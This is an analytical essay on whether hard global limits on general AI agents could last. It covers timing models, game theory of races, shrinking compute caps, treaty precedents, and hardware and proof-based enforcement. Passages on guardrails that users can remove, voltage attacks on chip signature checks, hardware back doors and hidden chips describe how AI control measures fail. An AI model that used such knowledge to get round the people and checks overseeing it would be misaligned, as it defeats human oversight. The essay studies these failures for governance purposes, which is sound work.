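In *The choice before us*, the last chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at about the human level while people go on building better tools. People could decide to go further, but only with strong safety guarantees and after "a meaningful global dialogue". The limits could therefore outlast the danger, because a general agent that was proven safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it. Aguirre is willing to wait because he expects tools to supply most of what people want from AI. Carlsmith guesses that giving up general agents will be a bigger loss than Aguirre hopes, and RAND's simulations support this guess, though their tool economy is unrealistically weak.

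Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept the whole argument. They call for a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They think even today's most brilliant researchers are not clever enough to make it safe. They would use the halt to enhance human intelligence, then let the enhanced people solve the problem.

Carlsmith expects this to take well over a decade. Scientists would have to develop the enhancement and create the enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of a biological brain. A computer copy of a human brain could think faster, but he believes scientists are still far from making one they could trust, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves, one of the dangers the plan should prevent.

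Carlsmith sees both a halt and tool AI as stages on the way to safe superintelligence and thinks neither is well suited to being permanent. He argues that permanent limits need permanent enforcement, which is dangerous and hard to sustain, and that never getting the main benefits of superintelligence could itself be a catastrophe. He also thinks the world probably can't avoid building superintelligence forever, because no halt will be tight enough. If he is right, no government can rely on tools forever, and one that plans to would do better to spend the time making agents safe.

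### What waiting costs people now alive

Bostrom asks whether the danger justifies long limits in the first place. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, all of whom will die of something else if nobody finds a cure for ageing. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. A safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch increases life expectancy as long as:

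(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

This model compares launching at once with never launching, so it counts against a permanent ban but not against a temporary one. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk over time. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

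*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

When the logarithm is negative, it is best not to wait at all. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Unless the risk is very high, the best halt is shortest when research makes either rapid progress or almost none. A halt of fifteen years is about right if the risk starts at 95% and falls by a tenth each year. A permanent ban is best only if the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it.

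The model leaves out future generations, which Carlsmith considers a glaring moral omission. Bostrom did so deliberately, and he warns in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors. If extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who might live later, much longer delays become worthwhile.

Carlsmith also thinks that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high, since only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. With Carlsmith's rate, the best delay for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year rises from 9 years to 20. However, if the rate stayed at 0.75%, people would live another 133 years on average. That rate fits the first years of a delay well but is too low for later decades, when the people now alive will be old.

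Good tools would weaken the case for lifting restrictions on agents quickly. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then expose people to about as much risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. If narrow AI could deliver such medicine during a halt, most people alive would lose far less if agents stayed illegal. But Bostrom doubts that pre-superintelligent AI would reduce death rates quickly, partly because new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

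### When is it rational to hold back?

Even a government that wants the limits to last may break them if it expects its rivals to break them. People often compare AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the risk of extinction can change this. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence and its rival does not, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if both hold back.

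Carlsmith does not put numbers on the political outcomes. Suppose a country values a world order that it leads at 1, a shared one at 0.7, one led by its rival at 0.3 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The expected values for the country are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| **Country races** | 0.50 | 0.31 |

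If the rival holds back, the country does better by holding back too, because 90% of 0.7 is more than 50% of 1, but if the rival races, the country should race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It is stable for both countries to hold back or for both to race. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 59% likely to do the same.

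The result depends heavily on how dangerous a country believes superintelligence to be. A government that puts the risk of racing at 5% values racing alone at 0.95. It values holding back at 0.7 at most, even if that removes all risk, so it would race whatever its rival promised. If mutual restraint still carries a 10% risk, any government that puts the risk of racing below 37% does better by racing alone. Such a government will keep to an agreement only if others can punish it for racing.

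Better tools also help, because they make a shared order without agents more attractive. If tools are so poor that the country values this order at only 0.5, holding back is worth 0.45 and racing alone is better. The two choices are equally good when the country values the order at about 0.56. A tools-only agreement can therefore be stable even if agents are more productive, provided tools are good enough and governments remain afraid.

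That fear may not last. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems would make the danger visible. A successful halt would remove that evidence. After twenty years without a more capable agent, few officials would have seen a serious incident first-hand, and some might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. The country's estimate of the risk could then fall below 37% even though agents were as dangerous as before.

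### Trust, monitoring and the temptation to stop second

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how rivals stop a dangerous race when they cannot be sure of each other. In the model, two firms improve their AI at the same speed. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. A firm that stops can never start again.

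If both firms are rational and each immediately sees when the other stops, they race only until the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the percentage by which another year of development would raise a firm's profits. After that, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay before a firm discovers that its rival has stopped, and a chance that the rival is of a type that never stops. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. Take the paper's illustrative numbers, which imply a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, and an average delay of two years:

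- Below about 9%, both firms race until disaster strikes.
- Between about 9% and 17%, both may stop at once or both may race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above about 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems unlikely to do so. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These percentages are low because the assumed risk is so high that almost any chance of ending the race is worth taking. If the chance of disaster in the first year is only 45%, under the same formulas each firm must believe there is more than about a 38% chance that its rival is rational. Rivals need more trust when they believe the danger is smaller, which is a problem for a halt during which people gradually stop worrying.

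Better monitoring can also do harm before it helps. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If it takes more than about 2.3 years to discover that a rival has stopped, both firms can still stop together. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, both always race. Faster detection means each firm loses less by continuing to develop until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 7 months, because the rival will then respond quickly enough. Inspections every year or two could therefore leave such rivals worse off than no inspections.

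A government cannot promise to stop forever, because its successor may change the policy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models firms that can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the leading AI is ahead of it. The economists compare two outcomes, one in which firms race and one in which they keep pace with safety research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both outcomes are stable when it is intermediate, and only keeping pace is stable when it is high. The limit on AI in this model rises as research advances, much as it does under Carlsmith's system of staged approvals.

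Firms would hold back only at a risk far higher than society should accept. Suppose profits grow by 25% a year when both firms develop at full speed, and safety research advances at 40% of that speed. Developing only as fast as safety research is then more profitable than racing only if the race carries a risk of disaster of at least 15% a year (60% of 25%). By Jones's rule, RAND's mean growth gap would justify an extinction risk of only 0.63% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's firms tolerate more risk because they lose only their profits in a disaster. If they also counted other people's losses, they would hold back at a lower risk.

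Secrecy makes restraint even harder. A firm that can hide its best AI for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A permanent ban on agents gives everyone a reason to hide agent development, so the ban's success depends on how quickly others would notice violations.

### Why a lasting limit has to tighten

A fixed cap on computing power does not hold AI's capability constant. At the rate that Carlsmith uses, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Ten years contain 15 such periods, so a government that wants to keep capability where it is would have to cut the cap by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. The size of the cut depends strongly on the rate, for which Carlsmith cites a range of 5 to 14 months:

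| Duration of the limit | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20-fold | 180-fold | 4,100-fold |
| 10 years | 380-fold | 33,000-fold | 17 million-fold |
| 15 years | 7,400-fold | 5.9 million-fold | 69 billion-fold |

The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations allows a training run that would occupy roughly 1,000 advanced chips for a month. After ten years at the middle rate, the equivalent limit would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and one of these chips could perform that many in less than a day. Inspectors can find a data centre with a thousand such chips by its size and electricity use, but they cannot find every computer that contains one of them.

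Even if a halt slowed progress enough to double the halving time to 16 months, the cap would have to fall 180-fold in ten years to hold capability constant. A fixed cap would be enough only if progress stopped.

A shrinking cap would also keep the tools meant to replace agents from improving much. Better methods would let developers build and keep selling today's medical adviser with far less computing power, but they could not train a much more capable one. To let tools improve without letting agents improve too, governments would need different limits for narrow and general systems. Inspectors would then have to examine what developers were training, because the number of operations used in training would not show whether a system was narrow or general.

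### Surveillance, power and endurance

At first, monitoring might affect only chipmakers and the owners of large data centres. As the cap fell, it would have to reach universities, small companies and eventually people's homes. Carlsmith thinks checking for secret research on algorithms would require much more frightening surveillance than monitoring chips, even if AI helped protect people's privacy. Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

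Rival states have no neutral regulator, so the power to decide who may build advanced AI is hard to separate from the power to build it. Carlsmith therefore sees pressure towards a single international project or towards one dominant country that imposes the rules on the rest. Unrestrained development might also concentrate power in the companies or governments that win the race, but permanent limits would give whoever enforces them a lasting reason to stay in charge.

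Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which end an authority's powers on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. Sunset clauses would protect people against an entrenched authority, but each renewal vote would also give opponents of the limits on agents a chance to end them.

Even a well-designed regime would have to survive a long series of elections, wars and recessions. If its chance of collapse were 3% a year, the regime would have a 22% chance of lasting 50 years. At 1% a year, it would have a 61% chance of lasting 50 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. The yearly chance of collapse would have to be below about 0.7% for the regime to be more likely than not to last a century.

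Bostrom also worries about the opposite failure, in which limits outlast their purpose. As long as the people deciding are healthy and comfortable, they and their successors may always prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in a world of many independent developers, but a single international authority with the power to set the date for lifting the limits could postpone it indefinitely. A tightly enforced global ban would also leave no country where people could see what the rest of the world was missing.

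### A permanent ban that a signatory broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a permanent ban can remain in force while a major power violates it. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has unlimited duration and forbids countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate to check compliance.

The Soviet Union joined the convention, then ran a huge secret weapons programme at many sites for years. Carlsmith attributes this partly to the lack of effective verification. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

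Limits on AI would at first be easier to verify than this treaty, because training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, whereas biological weapons research can take place in ordinary-looking laboratories. Inspectors would gradually lose that advantage as the computing power needed for a dangerous agent fell. Governments would also face more commercial pressure, because many companies want to sell agents and few ever wanted to sell biological weapons.

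The Soviet programme did not cause a global catastrophe. The convention remained useful despite it because most countries had little reason to develop biological weapons, and the treaty made them harder to justify. A ban on dangerous agents has less room for failure. If a single superintelligent agent could cause human extinction, seventeen years of undetected cheating by one country could defeat the purpose of the ban, even if every other country complied.

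## What could make permanent restrictions unnecessary?

If one hidden agent could cause a catastrophe, a ban has to hold everywhere for as long as agents stay dangerous. There are five main ways to reduce that burden. Some would weaken the motive to build unrestricted agents or limit the harm they can do, while others would only make a ban easier to keep.

| Route | What must be true | Violators it tolerates | Effect on the restriction |
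|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with guarantees | They match unrestricted agents on price, performance, range of tasks and speed of improvement | Few | Makes it cheaper to obey |
| Guardrails on agents | Users cannot or do not want to remove them | Few | Makes it cheaper to obey |
| Defences against rogue agents | They block every kind of attack that could do catastrophic harm | Many for software attacks, few for biological ones | Could end it for some agents |
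| Chips with built-in limits | Nearly all powerful chips have the limits, and nobody can disable them | Hardly any with a stock of other chips | Keeps it and automates it |
| Tools that make agents safe | Tools can do the research, and the resulting methods cost almost nothing to use | Few, unless safe agents can protect people from unsafe ones | Could end it |

### Agents that come with guarantees

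A guaranteed-safe system can be an agent. If it could do everything an unrestricted agent does at about the same price, and it improved as fast, hospitals and trading firms would lose little by obeying a law that required safety guarantees.

The world model remains the main obstacle. Some people think the world is too chaotic to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, which would be impossible if nobody could model the world accurately. This is a fair answer, but a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the agent might choose, even though an attacker needs only one that works. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be a general AI.

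Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that neural networks owe their power to how they learn, not how they run, so verified code extracted from a trained network need not perform worse. Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers such code uncompetitive, and points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a network with only a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The software proofs of 2026 do not address this objection, because they concern ordinary programs and not trained networks.

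Even if guaranteed-safe AI performed as well as unrestricted agents, some people would still have a motive to cheat. A safety specification forbids certain actions, such as attacking a rival's computers, and anyone who wants to take those actions needs an agent without that specification. With guarantees, governments would therefore replace a ban on agents with a requirement to verify them. Most developers could meet this requirement cheaply, but governments would still have to catch those who didn't comply.

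### Guardrails that users can remove

Developers could instead keep their agents and add a guardrail, such as Scientist AI. A company could sell the two together, and a regulator could require customers to buy both.

A violator has little reason to keep the guardrail. Someone who wants to do harm will switch it off, and someone who only wants a cheaper agent may do the same. In the earlier hospital example, the expected harm from the agent's failures is 40 a year. A guardrail that costs 10 a year and halves the risk would reduce this harm by 20. Society would gain from it, but the hospital would gain only if it bears more than half of the harm.

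Some violators would want a guardrail for their own protection. A government that secretly builds an agent to gain an advantage over its rivals, for example, does not want to lose control of it. The government might use a guardrail to prevent accidents at home and still let the agent attack other countries. Publishing good guardrails for anyone to copy could therefore prevent some accidents, but not deliberate attacks.

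Hardware could stop ordinary customers from removing the guardrail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model's weights, so that the model runs only on approved chips with its safeguards switched on. Customers could still use the agent privately. The chips would not stop a violator who trained an agent on ordinary hardware.

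### Defences against rogue agents

Society could also make rogue agents less harmful. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. In their plan, design software would release only molecules proven safe for people, data centres would run only certified programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. The group's bots could not flood social media afterwards, because they could not prove they were human.

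The group has to get past every check, so if three independent checks each caught half of all attempts, one in eight would succeed. But the checks would probably not be independent. For example, the design software and the DNA synthesiser would rely on the same knowledge of which molecules are harmful.

| Attack | What verified defences could stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Entry through flaws in verified code | Stolen passwords, bribed staff and older systems |
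| Theft of money or secrets | Flaws in payment and encryption software | Tricking the owner into handing them over |
| Sabotage of a power grid | Commands outside set physical limits | Physical attacks on equipment |
| Persuasion | Perhaps large numbers of fake accounts | Messages that real people believe and repeat |
| Biological attack | Orders for known dangerous sequences | New pathogens, and synthesisers without the check |

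Verified defences work best against software attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, and AI has made the proofs much easier to produce. A correct proof also holds against any number of attackers, whereas if a defence fails 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. However, an agent that talks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the proof does not stop it.

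Biology is much harder because nobody has an adequate model of the human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest living cells, and a human body contains trillions of far more complicated ones. Defence against new pathogens would have to rely mainly on other measures, such as faster vaccine development.

With better defences, an agent would have to be more capable before it was too dangerous to allow. Governments might then lift the limits on an agent whose only dangerous skill is hacking, however many people had a copy, but they could not lift them on an agent that could design a pandemic pathogen.

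### Chips that refuse to run unproven code

Tegmark and Omohundro would also have chips enforce the limits. Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. With this method, a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a given specification. The computer checks the proof and does not run the program if the proof is missing or wrong, so the computer's owner does not have to trust whoever wrote the program.

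The plan extends this idea from the chip factory to the machines that an AI controls:

1. Factories sell only chips that check for proofs.
2. The chips run only an operating system that has a proof of its own.
3. The operating system runs only programs with proofs, and riskier programs have to meet stricter specifications.
4. An AI is one of these programs, so it needs a proof, for example that it cannot copy itself to another computer.
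5. Drones, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous machines demand a proof before they act.

The proof checker, which people have to trust, can be small. One for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the proof's length. The operating system could record which programs it had checked, so it would check each only once. Regulators could also issue digital tokens that chips need to keep running, and shut down an AI by withholding them.

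Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. They add that if no proof of a system's safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. This second claim is correct in principle for a computer with a finite number of states. In practice, the shortest proof that a program is safe may be too long for anyone to find, so chips that require such proofs would also reject some safe programs.

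Petrie and colleagues propose a design that checks simpler rules, such as a limit on the computing power used in training. An extra processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure protects both. The chip might stop working unless it received an update every three months, and several states might have to approve any change to the rules. Such a chip could not detect whether a program was looking for security holes to repair them or to exploit them.

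Both designs keep the restriction and automate it. A new government could not easily abandon rules built into its chips, which would help a halt survive elections. But if several states have to approve every change, one of them could keep agents illegal even after they become safe.

States that make chips could still leave gradually by producing ordinary ones again. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, they would have no reason to do so if three conditions hold: others detect a defector early enough to keep its chance of winning the race to 75% or less, states believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and they value victory at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. The country in the earlier stag-hunt example, which valued leadership at 1 and a shared order at 0.7 (a ratio of about 1.4), would just meet the last condition.

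### Tampering and chips already sold

A proof about a chip's design does not cover a chip that somebody has altered. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an attack that disturbs the voltage at the exact moment a chip checks a digital signature, so that the chip accepts unauthorised software. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a hidden part, added during manufacturing, that slowly charges up when a program uses a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door. Their list of unsolved problems includes proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips also produce a lot of heat, which an enclosure has to release without becoming easier to open.

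How much protection the chips need depends on who might violate the treaty. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors whether someone has opened it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this the right standard for a treaty and compares it to nuclear inspections. Such an enclosure would deter a government that wanted to cheat secretly, but a government that openly left the treaty could break the seals and keep using the chips. To prevent this, the chips would have to disable themselves when someone opened the enclosure. An enemy might then trigger the mechanism to shut down a country's AI.

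Chips already sold are a bigger problem, because nobody can build a new processor into an existing chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones from frontier AI development. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years might fit within a fifteen-year halt, but the estimate assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing rapidly. If a halt slowed chip production, replacing the old chips would take longer. After ten years of algorithmic progress, even chips too slow for today's frontier might be enough to train a dangerous agent. Add-on devices for old chips would be quicker to introduce but easier to detach.

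Governments would therefore have to find the old chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15% of the chips, and somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

Satellites reliably detect data centres with more than about 10,000 advanced chips. A month-long training run at the MIRI draft's limit needs only about 1,000, so inspectors might have to find such a site through electricity records, sales documents or informants. As dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail. New chips can help by reporting their location, but *Near-Term Verification Methods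 for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that such methods detect violations and do not enforce the rules by themselves.

Built-in limits can therefore hold back anyone who has only new chips, but very few people who have enough old ones. Because running a finished model takes so few chips, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that one proposed check on chip use would be reliable only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

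### Using tools to make agents safe

Tool AI could also substitute for agents temporarily while doing the research needed to make them safe. Governments would lift the limits once the research succeeded. Even if Amdahl's law limited the speed-up from tools to fivefold, a fifteen-year halt could produce up to 75 years' worth of safety research at today's pace.

Tools seem well suited to research whose answers people or programs can check. They can look for proofs, write software and analyse the inner workings of neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI able to turn its own knowledge into code might need to be as intelligent as a person, and that it could be built too late for safety. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because a halt that began today would leave very capable models available as tools.

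Tools will find it harder to show that a method that works on existing agents will also work on more capable ones. During a halt, nobody is allowed to build the more capable agents needed for the test. Theory and experiments on weaker agents can help, but some uncertainty will remain until governments raise the limit. Carlsmith's staged approvals would let researchers test the method on slightly stronger agents before going further. Tools can therefore probably do much of the work, but the last part requires carefully controlled agents.

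The method also has to be cheap. If it carries no safety tax, almost every developer will adopt it, and governments could lift most restrictions. If it adds 20% to the cost, some developers will skip it unless the law requires it. Even if the method is free, someone might deliberately build an unsafe agent, perhaps using the same research into how networks work. Governments could lift all restrictions only if safe agents and other defences could contain the unsafe ones.

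### Substitutes and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is a useful comparison because it restricted a profitable technology before good substitutes were ready. CFCs were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, but they destroyed the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC production and use by 1998, and both fell by more than 80% within a decade.

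People disagree about whether the substitutes or the agreement came first. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified a leading alternative in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. It attributes the company's later support for regulation to the chance to sell substitutes. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, argues that the agreement led companies to develop substitutes. Manufacturers had stopped research around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

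Dugoua counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes, and compared them with those on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The protocol increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method gave increases of 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually, whereas a sudden jump would have suggested that companies had been hiding finished inventions.

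The two accounts are compatible. Chemists had known about the substitute molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them. The first reductions were easy because firms could recycle CFCs or use them more efficiently. As substitutes improved, governments strengthened the agreement in 1990 and 1992 until it required a complete ban. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement and threatened to ban imports made with CFCs, so a country gained little by staying out.

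By 2010 countries had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The remaining 2% were HCFCs, which companies had introduced as substitutes for CFCs. Governments had much more trouble phasing out methyl bromide, a pesticide.

Safe AI designs might also stay expensive until a binding limit gives companies a reason to improve them. Governments could start by requiring guarantees where they are nearly affordable, such as in hospital drug supply, and extend the requirement as costs fall. Such requirements might give a few suppliers a lot of power over prices. C2ES (2015), an American climate think tank, describes similar worries about patents, supply and prices when countries planned to replace HFCs, a later generation of CFC substitutes that warm the climate. The ban on CFCs remains in force and is still needed, even though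 good substitutes made it cheap to obey.

The comparison with CFCs also fails because a substitute for an AI agent has to match a product that keeps improving. A refrigerator needs the same things from its coolant every year, so a substitute that matched CFCs in 1990 still matched them in 2000. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a safe system that was equally good when the halt ended would have to become about 33,000 times as efficient within ten years to keep up.

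Cheating could also do more damage with AI than with CFCs. Finke describes ozone loss as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential. A country that secretly made 1% of the world's former output of CFCs would do about 1% of the damage, whereas a single AI agent built in secret might cause a catastrophe. Trade penalties would also be harder to enforce for AI, because customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot test whether an illegal AI agent designed it.
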